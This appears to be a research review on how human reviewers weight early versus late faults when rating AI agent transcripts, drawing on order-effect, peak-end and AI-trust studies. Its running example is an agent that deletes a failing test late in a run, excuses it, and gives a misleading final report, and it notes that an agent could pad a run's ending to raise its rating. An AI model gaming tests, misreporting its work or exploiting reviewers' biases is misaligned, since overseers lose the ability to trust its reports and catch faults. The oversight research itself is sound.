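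None of the direct comparisons between the two versions was significant, so we can't conclude that spreading evidence over days causes recency. A reviewer who reads a transcript in one sitting is also closer to the short version. Participants had to predict the outcome of each event after learning whether they had taken the medicine, which probably kept them more alert than someone scrolling through a log.

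Other studies of causal learning have found primacy, including *Primacy in causal strength judgments*. Rottman and Zhang describe one proposed explanation, that people use working memory to form an early hypothesis and hold on to it. Earlier experiments support this explanation, since they found more recency when participants had extra things to remember. But Wu and colleagues found that a heavier memory load increased the advantage of the early number when people were given numerical anchors. It is therefore hard to predict whether an overloaded transcript reviewer would favor early or late evidence.

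In *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, Kóbor, Kardos and colleagues (2021) used a gambling task to test whether a longer initial experience has a more lasting effect. Eighty young adults inflated 30 virtual balloons, earning points for each pump but losing the balloon's points if it burst. The first five or ten balloons were unusually lucky or unlucky. Participants adjusted when their luck changed, but the early experience continued to affect how much risk they took. Ten balloons did not reliably have a more lasting influence than five. The study measured people's own choices rather than their ratings of someone else, but it gives little support to the idea that 35 good steps protect an agent's rating much more than 15.

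### When people answer only at the end

Primacy is clearest in tasks with a single final answer. In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), participants saw a series of numbers and guessed the average at the end. Earlier numbers influenced the guesses much more than later ones. This fits the prediction for simple material. It also shows that primacy can occur without the cause Asch proposed, early items changing the meaning of later ones, because a 7 means the same thing anywhere in a list.

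*The primacy order effect in complex decision making* reports primacy with more demanding material. Participants read 48 sentences about four cars, covering 12 attributes for each car, and then chose the one they would buy. Two of the cars had the same good and bad points, but one had its good points first and the other had them last. Whether the result fits the belief-adjustment model depends on whether one counts the attributes per car or all the sentences. Twelve complex attributes are a short series, which should produce recency, while 48 sentences are a long one, which should pull people towards primacy.

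The content of the late evidence may matter as much as the number of items. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes simulator experiments with Patriot air defence officers. Experienced officers reached different conclusions when the same information came in a different order, whether they worked alone or in pairs. They showed primacy when they could explain away the latest information and recency when they could not.

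In the running example, the agent gives such an explanation in its reasoning. A reader who accepts it can keep their good opinion of the first 35 steps. If the agent had deleted the test without comment, the same reader might have found the deletion much harder to excuse.

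## Do endings and worst moments count for more than beginnings?

A reader who rates a long run only at the end relies partly on memory. Research on how people look back on experiences such as pain and films suggests that the most intense moment and the last one influence their ratings most, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. If the rule applies to transcripts, a late fault should hurt an agent's rating badly, contrary to the worry that a good beginning protects it. But most of the evidence comes from people judging something they lived through, and results for computer use and conversation are mixed.

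### Cold water and the peak-end rule

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way, then continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one, although it included all the pain of the short one and more.

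The students' choices depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

In its simplest form, the rule is

rating = (peak + end) / 2

This is a weighted average in which two moments share all the weight and the rest get none.

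Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman that is closer to transcript rating, because participants only read a record. They saw discomfort scores from 0 to 10 that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole episode was. The peak and end scores accounted for 94% of the variance in their judgments. Participants thought the series 2-5-8 was much worse than 2-5-8-4, which has an extra five minutes of discomfort. Averaging the peak and end scores gives 8 for the shorter series and 6 for the longer one, even though total discomfort rises from 15 to 19.

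The length of the episode explained only another 3% of the variance. This weak effect of length is called duration neglect, and it also appeared among patients who had a colonoscopy (a bowel examination). The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how patients rated them afterwards. The doctors and nurses present, who felt none of the pain, also judged it by its worst and final moments.

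People can neglect duration even when they remember it. Seventeen of the 32 students in the cold-water experiment correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but students' beliefs about duration had little to do with which trial they chose. In the terms used for transcripts, these 17 students discounted the extra half-minute of pain rather than missing it.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a review of later research, combined 174 effect sizes. The peak-end measure correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). It predicted them better than the first moment did, and duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well.

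The plain average can explain some of the original results. Relief at the end of the long trial lowered the average discomfort as well as the final discomfort. Adding a 4 to the series 2-5-8 also lowers the average, but only from 5 to 4.75, which doesn't easily explain why people thought the shorter series was much worse. Reordering the same moments is a cleaner test of whether endings get extra weight, because it leaves the average unchanged.

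### What the rule predicts for a late deletion

Suppose again that a reader of the running example would give 90 points to each of the eight properly converted test files and 10 to the file with the deleted test. For the table, suppose also that the reader notices the deletion and that the worst moment counts as the peak.

| How the reader forms the rating | Deletion in the last file | Deletion in the first file | D |
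|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the nine files | 81.1 | 81.1 | 0 |
| Peak-end, with the last file as the end | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| Peak-end, with the closing report as the end | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The worst moment lowers the rating wherever it comes, so any order effect must come from the ending. In the bottom row, the reader is assumed to take the agent's closing report at face value and give it 90. Since the report is the same in both versions, the rule then predicts a heavy penalty for the deletion but no order effect. A reader who misses the deletion would give 90 in every peak-end case.

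Under duration neglect, a long good opening would not protect an agent's rating. If the agent had converted 80 files properly instead of eight, the plain average would rise to 89.0, but the peak-end ratings would not change. The agent could raise its peak-end rating by adding a harmless, mediocre segment at the end. One segment scored 60 after the deletion would raise that rating from 10 to 35, while lowering the plain average from 81.1 to 79.0.

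Treating the worst moment as the peak is an assumption. The original experiments mostly concerned experiences that were unpleasant throughout. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores of 90 and 10 are equally far from the middle, and a reader might instead remember an especially clever piece of debugging as the peak of the run.

### Judging someone else's record

Endings also matter when people judge other people's lives. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, participants thought a very happy life was better if it stopped suddenly than if it went on for a few more years that were only fairly pleasant. They also preferred a terrible life with extra, moderately bad years to one without them.

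Newman, Lockhart and Keil (2014), in *"End-of-life" biases in moral evaluations of others*, found a similar effect for moral character, which is closer to what a safety reviewer judges. Across four experiments, people gave more weight to how someone behaved at the end of their life, even if that person had behaved in the opposite way for far longer. This happened only when the change was intentional and came immediately before death, apparently because people thought it revealed the person's "true self". The agent in the running example also deletes the test deliberately, so a reader might decide that step 36 shows what it is really like. But a run usually ends because the task is finished, and it is unclear whether readers would treat that as being as significant as a death.

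The wording of the rating question may matter too. Zauberman, Diehl and Ariely (2006), in *Hedonic versus informational evaluations*, contrasted judgments of how people feel about a sequence with judgments of what it contained. *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* (Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin, 2017) describes one of the 2006 experiments, in which participants watched a display of a job applicant's right and wrong answers to 30 test questions. Their satisfaction with the applicant depended most on the later answers, but their estimates of how many answers were correct depended most on the earlier ones. By analogy, asking raters how satisfied they are with a run might give later steps more weight, while asking how much of the work was correct might give earlier steps more weight.

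In Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues' *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, 38 people read lists of six words and rated how pleasant each list was from 0 to 100. Some lists contained one negative word among neutral ones. The negative word lowered the rating more when it came first (d = 0.31) or last (d = 0.22) than when it came in the middle. People can therefore show both primacy and recency in the same task.

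Aldrovandi and colleagues also asked people to recall the words after each rating. Ratings averaged 15.7 points below those for neutral lists when people recalled the negative word, and 8.5 points below when they did not. The link between memory and judgment was stronger than the one Dreben and colleagues found with descriptions of people. The results suggest that a fault a rater can no longer recall might still lower the score, but by less than one they remember.

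If the recency effect depends on memory, a break before rating should weaken it. Aldrovandi and colleagues cite an experiment by Montgomery and Unnava in which people read about a holiday with good and bad incidents. Those who gave immediate ratings preferred a holiday that got better, but after a delay people preferred one that got worse.

*All's Eco-Friendly That Ends Eco-Friendly (If Remembered as Such)* (Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect of delay. Participants made a series of shopping choices between labelled foods, then rated how environmentally friendly the whole series was. An item with a bad label lowered the rating more at the end of the series than at the beginning. Doing arithmetic after every choice did not reduce this effect, but a longer period of distraction before the rating did. A reviewer who waits until after lunch to score a transcript might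 therefore penalise a deletion near the end less than one who scores it straight away.

### Search sessions and computer interfaces

People who use a search engine for a complex task typically make several queries, much as an agent takes several steps. In *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2019) had people do such tasks in a laboratory and rate their satisfaction with each query and with the whole session. Session satisfaction correlated most strongly with satisfaction with the last query. Within a single query, the relevance of the top results had an important influence on satisfaction, which Liu and colleagues call a primacy effect, but the usefulness of the pages people clicked on was a much better guide to their satisfaction.

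People often stop searching because they have found what they need or have given up, so they can judge from the last query whether the search succeeded. That query could therefore deserve more weight, just as a rater might reasonably care most about the finished code. A correlation from ordinary sessions cannot show whether people give the last query more weight for this reason or because of bias.

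A follow-up, *Cascade or Recency* (2020), combined recency with the common assumption that users pay less attention to later queries. Its measures of search quality account for both whether people examine a result and how much that result contributes to their overall satisfaction. This resembles the difference between a rater missing a fault and noticing it but giving it less weight. The new measures tracked user satisfaction well compared with existing ones, but the strength of both effects varied greatly with task difficulty and complexity. The researchers recommend different settings for different kinds of search, so there is no single recency weight to apply to transcripts.

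Cockburn and colleagues ran two experiments that compared series of the same tasks in different orders. In each task, participants dragged a square onto a target on a computer screen. The software sometimes helped by snapping the square into place, and sometimes snapped it to the wrong place, so the participant had to correct it. After each pair of series, participants chose which series they would rather repeat.

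In the first experiment, 63% of the 46 participants preferred the helpful tasks at the end rather than the beginning, and 63% preferred the unhelpful ones at the beginning. Neither result was significant, although participants did report more frustration when the unhelpful tasks came last. For the second experiment, Cockburn and colleagues recruited 73 people, made the unhelpful tasks more annoying and surrounded them with ordinary tasks only. They also added series with the unusual tasks in the middle to test primacy and recency separately.

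| Preference tested in the second experiment | Share who had it | p |
|---|---|---|
| Good end over good start | 68% | 0.047 |
| Good end over good middle | 81% | < 0.001 |
| Good start over good middle | 51% | 1.0 |
| Bad start over bad end | 74% | 0.006 |
| Bad middle over bad end | 60% | 0.31 |
| Bad middle over bad start | 37% | 0.18 |

These results show a recency effect but no primacy effect, which a plain average cannot explain. The evidence is weaker for bad endings, the case most relevant to late misbehaviour. People clearly preferred a bad start to a bad end, but their preference for a bad middle over a bad end was not significant.

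The recency effect may also fade quickly. When participants completed the series with the good end second, 94% preferred it to the series with the good start, compared with only 42% when they completed it first. Each series took less than 40 seconds, so even the earlier ending was still recent. In earlier tests of the peak-end rule with computers, the predicted preference appeared in only one of three conditions with online forms and one of eight with games.

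### Conversations and the people who rate them

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, collected 1,131 conversations in which a person played the part of a search system. Users rated each reply and then the whole conversation. The ratings of individual replies predicted the overall ratings better when earlier replies got more weight. This is evidence against recency, but the improvement was small. In one test, a model predicted which of two conversations a user had rated higher. Weighting the replies by position raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 87.4% with the users' own ratings of replies, and from 64.6% to 67.1% with other people's ratings.

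The conversations were also short, with about three replies on average. The first reply may often have dealt with the user's main question, in which case it deserved more weight. For both reasons, these conversations are a poor guide to how people rate a transcript with 40 steps.

Uno (2024), in *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, looked for the peak-end rule in spoken conversations and did not find it. The thesis had no ratings people made during the conversations. Instead, a language model estimated a score for every utterance from the words alone, and Uno names the inaccuracy of these estimates as a likely reason for the result. Errors in the scores would make the calculated peak and end wrong, which could easily hide a real effect. The ratings also concerned how the speakers' interests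 and actions depended on each other, not how good the conversation was.

Chu and colleagues also compared users' ratings with those of outside annotators, who read each conversation in full before rating it. When three annotators all gave a conversation the same grade, the user had given that grade in 62% of cases. Merging the top two grades raised this to 91%, so much of the disagreement was about whether a conversation was good or very good. Users and annotators agreed more often about single replies than about whole conversations.

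In 33 conversations, the user's and annotators' ratings differed by at least two grades out of a possible four, and in 29 of them the user gave the lower rating. Users complained that replies were too short, too long or too slow, and in one case that the tone was aggressive. An annotator can read a long answer or see that a reply took several minutes, but doesn't have to wait for the reply or find something they need in the answer.

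This difference limits what we can learn about transcript raters from interface experiments. A user who has struggled with the last four tasks is still annoyed when the rating question appears, whereas a reader may feel no annoyance. Users also have to rely on memory, while a reader can go back to step 4. But the studies of discomfort scores and word lists found that endings can have extra influence even on people who only read, so the effect does not require personal experience.

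Even those readers had an easier task than someone reviewing an agent. They could see from the discomfort scores exactly how bad each moment was, and a negative word was obvious among neutral ones. When an agent deletes a test, the change can look like any other edit, and the reader has to recognise it as a fault before it can count as the worst moment or a bad ending.

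## Does it matter when an AI system makes its errors?

Researchers have given people an AI system with a fixed set of errors and changed only when those errors occur. Early errors tended to do more lasting damage to people's willingness to follow the system's advice. When people rated their trust only once, at the end, ratings were lowest when a severe error came last. The largest study, with 713 participants, found small and inconsistent effects.

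### Trust, reliance and error detection

These experiments measure three outcomes. Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire, such as how reliable they think the system is. Reliance is what they do with the system's next output, such as changing their own answer to match its advice. Error detection is whether they recognise that an output is wrong.

The closest match to a safety rating is a single judgment of the system's record made after seeing all of it, since missed and discounted errors both affect that judgment. Error detection corresponds to noticing the deletion at step 36. Reliance is a poor match because someone rating a finished transcript is not about to take the agent's advice. It still matters indirectly, because a reader relies on the agent whenever they accept one of its claims without checking.

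The wording of the question matters too. The correct answer to "How often was the system right?" is the same in any order, so a difference between orders is bias. "Would you trust it with the next case?" requires a forecast, and a system that starts well and ends badly may be getting worse. Some loss of trust after late errors is then reasonable, which makes J negative in the formula bias = D − J. Reviewers also make a forecast when they decide whether an agent is safe to deploy, but not when they score how safely it behaved in this run.

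### Judging the system's record

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether first impressions affect experts and novices differently. They analysed data from 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university entomology courses. Everyone reviewed the same 40 pictures of insects and similar animals. Each picture came with a name from a simulated classifier and a highlighted area to explain the choice. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. One group saw all the right names first, and the other saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

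Order affected the experts' average trust but not the novices'. Experts who saw the wrong names first began with low trust, and it stayed low even though the classifier got the last 19 pictures right. One of them noticed the improvement but wrote that "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". Experts who saw the right names first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors came in, and 21 of the 28 described this drop.

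Average trust is a misleading measure of bias here, though. Someone who simply reported the percentage of names that had been right so far would average 80% over the eight reports if the right names came first and 17% if the wrong names came first, but would end at 47.5% either way. Judgments after the last picture are more informative. The experts' final estimates of the classifier's accuracy still differed by order (p < 0.001), in the direction of their first impressions, which is evidence of primacy. On the final trust questionnaire, the effect of order narrowly missed significance for experts and novices combined (p = 0.055).

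The novices overestimated the classifier in both orders, probably because they could not recognise its errors. Similarly, a transcript rater who can't tell that deleting the test was wrong would show no order effect, but that would not make them a good rater.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, used a task much closer to whole-transcript rating. Their 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children, and saw a simulated classifier label 14 images. In most groups the classifier made one mistake, either severe or mild, in which it flagged something harmless as dangerous. The mistake came first, last or at a random point. In the other groups the classifier made no mistakes. Participants rated their trust only once, after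 all the images, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last, so D is −0.10, a very slight recency effect. Trust was lowest, averaging 2.72, when the final mistake was severe, compared with 3.35 when it was mild. Among the "military operators", a severe final mistake reduced trust by 0.74 points compared with a mild first mistake, and by 0.85 compared with no mistake in the severe condition.

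Those comparisons change when the mistake happens, but they also change its severity or remove it. The cleanest test of order would compare the same severe mistake in first and last place, but Freel and colleagues don't list that comparison among their significant differences. When they left out the people who saw no mistake, the effect of timing was barely significant (p = 0.047) and its interaction with severity was not significant (p = 0.08). The study had 16 combinations of conditions, with only about 23 people in each. It therefore gives weak support for a recency effect.

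In the belief-adjustment model, recency occurs because later good work can undo the effect of an early mistake. Participants' comments fit this explanation. After the classifier made a mistake on the first image, one participant's view of it changed from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

The number of errors is a likely reason that early errors did lasting damage among the insect experts but not here. Twenty-one wrong names in a row are strong evidence of a bad classifier, while one mistake followed by 13 correct labels can look like a slip. The running example is closer to Freel and colleagues' experiment because it contains one serious fault in otherwise careful work.

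### Relying on later advice

*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments on people's reliance on a predictive algorithm. The algorithm made a substantial error either when people had just started using it or after extended use. The early error caused a large and persistent drop in reliance, while the late error caused a smaller, temporary one. But when users had more control over how to use the predictions, timing no longer had a significant effect. Transcript raters have a great deal of control, because they can accept one of the agent's claims and check the next, which is some reason to expect timing to affect them less.

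Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases, each before and after getting advice from an algorithm. Stated trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues think that good performance builds trust, which makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

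This is close to the worry that raters will discount a late fault, but the evidence is limited. A significant drop after early errors and a non-significant one after late errors do not prove that the two drops differ. Stated trust also fell after late errors, even though people kept following the advice. If they had rated the system then, they might have marked it down for an error that hardly affected their behaviour.

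*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) also found that errors affected people's stated opinions of an AI tool differently from their reliance on it. People used a generative AI tool less after seeing it make more errors. Whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks affected how well they expected the tool to perform, but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it.

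The algorithms in most of these studies supplied a label or advice. A chatbot can also argue for its answer, as an agent can in its reasoning and final report. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot with a good record makes a false claim.

In the third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them. About half of the students discussed each of the five questions with the language model GPT-4.5, which argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. In the first four conversations, it was either always right or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence (95% on average).

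Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave up their own correct answer if the assistant had been right four times, compared with 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

Jones and colleagues did not change the position of the same errors, so their result is not an order effect as defined here. It is also reasonable to doubt an adviser who has just been wrong four times. But the difference between 67% and 38% is striking, because both groups had an assistant with a perfect record and only one group knew it. Seeing earlier successes confirmed seems to have made people more willing to believe a false claim at the end. Test results and other tool outputs might provide similar confirmation in a transcript. If so, a reader who has seen eight files pass their tests might be more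 willing to accept the misleading report at step 40.

Their second experiment, with 128 students and no feedback, shows why reliance can be a poor guide to ratings. On the last question, the assistant persuaded 90% of students when its four earlier answers had all been right and 89% when they had all been wrong. But when asked how often it had said something incorrect, students gave the accurate assistant 3.0 on a 7-point scale and the inaccurate one 4.0. They had some sense of which assistant was worse but did not act on it. A rating might capture some of that knowledge, although one point is a small gap between an assistant that had always been right and one that had always been wrong.

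### Finding errors after a good start

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that a good start can make people careless. The researchers analysed the work of 110 students who used an AI search tool to check whether kitchen staff in 30 cooking videos had followed a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved objects and actions that the tool detected reliably, and another four exposed its weaknesses. Some students started with the first set and others with the second. About half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's results, such as the video segments it had used.

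Students who started with the tool's strengths gave more wrong answers about the rules. Order accounted for about 6% of the variation in error left after the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.058), equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation. Explanations neither reduced the errors nor changed the effect of order. Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra errors to over-reliance, because the students who started with the tool's strengths also reported using its explanations more.

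Other measures in the cooking study fit this account less well. The number of searches per rule did not depend on order, so there is no sign that a good start made students search less. Because the error score covered the whole set of rules, it cannot show whether the extra mistakes came near the end, when students who had started well reached the tool's weaknesses.

Seeing the tool's weaknesses first also had a drawback. Students who did so underestimated how accurately the tool detected the things it was good at (partial eta squared 0.056), and they were less confident in those estimates. Order had no significant effect on estimates for its weaknesses. It also made no significant difference when students predicted whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. They were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

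If the over-reliance account is right, a good opening can improve the reader's opinion of the agent and also make them less likely to find the fault that should lower it. An opening that raises suspicion might help the reader find the deletion but also lead them to undervalue the eight good conversions.

### A larger test of order

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier studies are inconclusive. They note that students in the cooking study chose what to inspect and could not correct the tool's outputs. An experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had found no order effect on trust across several sessions, but it measured only what people said. Pesenti and colleagues wanted to measure behaviour too, in a task that resembled real debugging of an AI model.

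In their first experiment, 359 people inspected 40 blurred photographs, each with a box marking where a fictitious classifier had supposedly found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. They all saw the same images, and 24 of the 40 boxes were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, and for another it fell from 80% to 40%. A third group saw 60% in both halves.

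Pesenti and colleagues measured accuracy by how much of the true face area a participant's box covered. They treated agreement with the classifier as trust shown in behaviour, and measured it by how much of the classifier's box the participant's box covered. Participants then answered a questionnaire about the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness.

| Average result in the first experiment | Most errors early | Errors spread evenly | Most errors late |
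|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, easy images | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Perceived accuracy and trust (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

The questionnaire is the measure most like a whole-transcript rating, and it showed no sign of an order effect (p = 0.909). The group that saw late errors rated the classifier 0.07 points higher than the group that saw early errors. The reported standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to +0.33 points, so a small effect in either direction is possible, but a large one is unlikely in this task.

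The only clear order effect was on difficult images with wrong boxes. People who saw most of the errors early agreed with these boxes less (0.19) than people who saw most of them late (0.24). Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early failures make people more cautious. But agreement was also 0.24 when the errors were spread evenly, so seeing few errors early did not make people more accepting.

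Even this result is hard to interpret, because the two groups saw most of their wrong boxes at different times. The early-error group saw 12 of its 16 wrong boxes in the first half, when people may have been paying closer attention, while the late-error group saw 12 in the second half. A difference in agreement could come from people's attention or practice at the time, rather than from the impression they had formed of the classifier.

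The late-error group was slightly more accurate on wrong boxes (0.70) than the evenly spread group (0.67), which does not support the idea that a good start makes people miss late errors. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people had become better at the task by the time most of the errors appeared, or that the difference was noise. With almost 13,000 judgments in the analysis, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

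The second experiment tested whether an impression carries over from one session to the next. Another 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images each. In the first, the classifier was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then told participants that the classifier was being updated with users' feedback. Five seconds later, everyone began the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were right.

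In that second session, average accuracy was 0.78 in all three groups. Agreement was 0.63 after the poor first session, 0.62 after the middling one and 0.61 after the good one, and order had no significant effect. Questionnaire scores did not differ either (p = 0.821). On wrong boxes, people who had started with the good classifier were again more accurate than those who had started with the poor one, by a tiny but significant margin (0.70 versus 0.68). Pesenti and colleagues think people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

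Their study is the strongest evidence so far against a large, general effect of error timing. Each experiment had three times as many participants as either study by Nourani's group, and it measured stated trust, behaviour and accuracy separately. But the change in performance was milder. The classifier went from 80% right to 40% right or the reverse, while the insect experts saw unbroken runs of right and then wrong names, or the reverse. A smaller difference between beginning and end should produce a smaller order effect.

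The task also made errors hard to ignore. Participants had to respond to every box, and even in the best half of a session one box in five was wrong, so they were constantly reminded to keep checking. Someone who has read 35 steps of a transcript without finding a fault has had no such reminder and doesn't have to examine step 36.

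## Do people who check agent transcripts miss misbehaviour that comes late?

There appears to be no published experiment in which people rate agent transcripts with the same misbehaviour placed either early or late. Researchers have watched people check agents' work, and many missed faults or never looked for them. This evidence helps explain why a reader might miss a late fault, but it doesn't show that late faults are harder to notice than early ones.

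### Experiments that come close

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) varied where an agent's error occurred. Their 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in runs of 8 to 16 steps. Most runs contained an error at an early, middle or late step. Participants checked the work either only at the end or also at intermediate points, and had to find the first wrong step so that the agent could redo everything from there.

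Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. An early error leaves more work to redo, so catching it quickly saves more time. We can't tell from this comparison whether people noticed early errors more often or rated them more harshly.

In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the eight participants usually looked at the final screenshot first and went back through the history only if the result seemed wrong. In the running example, the remaining tests pass and the result looks tidy, so someone who checks this way might never open the step with the deletion, whether it is step 4 or step 36.

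In five of the 40 trials, participants missed an error. Three of these were in the cooking game, where people could see that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later. This expectation would mainly cause people to miss early errors, since an agent that goes wrong near the end has little time to recover.

Experts who read every step can detect misbehaviour very well. For *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that start to misbehave partway through a task, three security engineers read 100 transcripts and flagged the first step that looked suspicious. Their joint score for timely detection was 0.92 out of 1. That score combines all positions in the transcript, so they could still have been worse at detecting late misbehaviour. For example, if a quarter of the misbehaviour began in the last quarter of the run and all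 the engineers' failures were there, they would have caught only 68% of the late cases.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to identify. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looked for errors in 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps in total, and had to give a specific reason for each error. Their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.538, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Before researchers can count a late error as missed, they need to show that careful readers would agree it was an error.

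An early mistake may also become visible only at the end. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined 619 failed runs by agents that operate computers. In 602 of them, the error became explicit before the recording ended, and in 60% of those, the evidence first appeared at the final step. The median delay between the cause and the evidence was 17 steps. Readers who pay less attention near the end of a transcript could therefore miss early mistakes as well as late ones.

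### What people miss when they check an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. None of them varied where an error appeared.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price, so it guessed. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said "I'm just gonna trust it".

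In the second study, people judged finished runs with the help of a summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when it was a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The two formats were tested on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the way it started the trajectory" seemed logical, which closely matches the worry that a good beginning leads people to miss later errors. But this is a single comment, and the participant may have missed the error for another reason and justified the answer afterward.

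The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked the checklist to the full record. Each participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each display. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. The effect size was −0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but its confidence interval included zero. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18).

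Judging from the reported averages, this small gain came entirely from right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. They recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but with the new one their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a 7-point scale (g = 0.85).

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar misplaced confidence among people working with a coding agent. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. In one of these, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

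Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high in those 43 tasks as when they fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, these people did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. Similarly, a record that a reader opened step 36 would not prove that they understood what happened there.

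*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people encountered than whether they corrected the ones they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did not improve people's interventions as much. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to require their judgment, and a deletion that looks routine may not seem to.

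### Why a late fault could escape notice

A late fault could be harder to notice even if the reader has formed no impression of the agent, partly because attention declines during a long watch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps, with an occasional double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate rose little over the rest of the two-hour watch.

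Transcript readers can pause or slow down, but Mackworth's participants could not. The OSReward annotators also spent, on average, much less time reading a transcript than the first half-hour of Mackworth's test. A decline like the one he found therefore seems more likely in a reviewer's fifth transcript of the day, or in a run with hundreds of tool calls, than between steps 4 and 36 of one short transcript.

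Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed a faster decline among four software engineers using a coding agent. The engineers concentrated while planning the task, but two looked away from the screen while the agent worked, and they put little effort into checking the code at the end. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the agent's script contained. Planning and checking are different activities, so time alone may not explain the decline. Four people are also too few to establish how common this is.

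The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly have to approve a running agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. Someone rating a finished transcript doesn't have to approve actions, but may skim routine steps for similar reasons.

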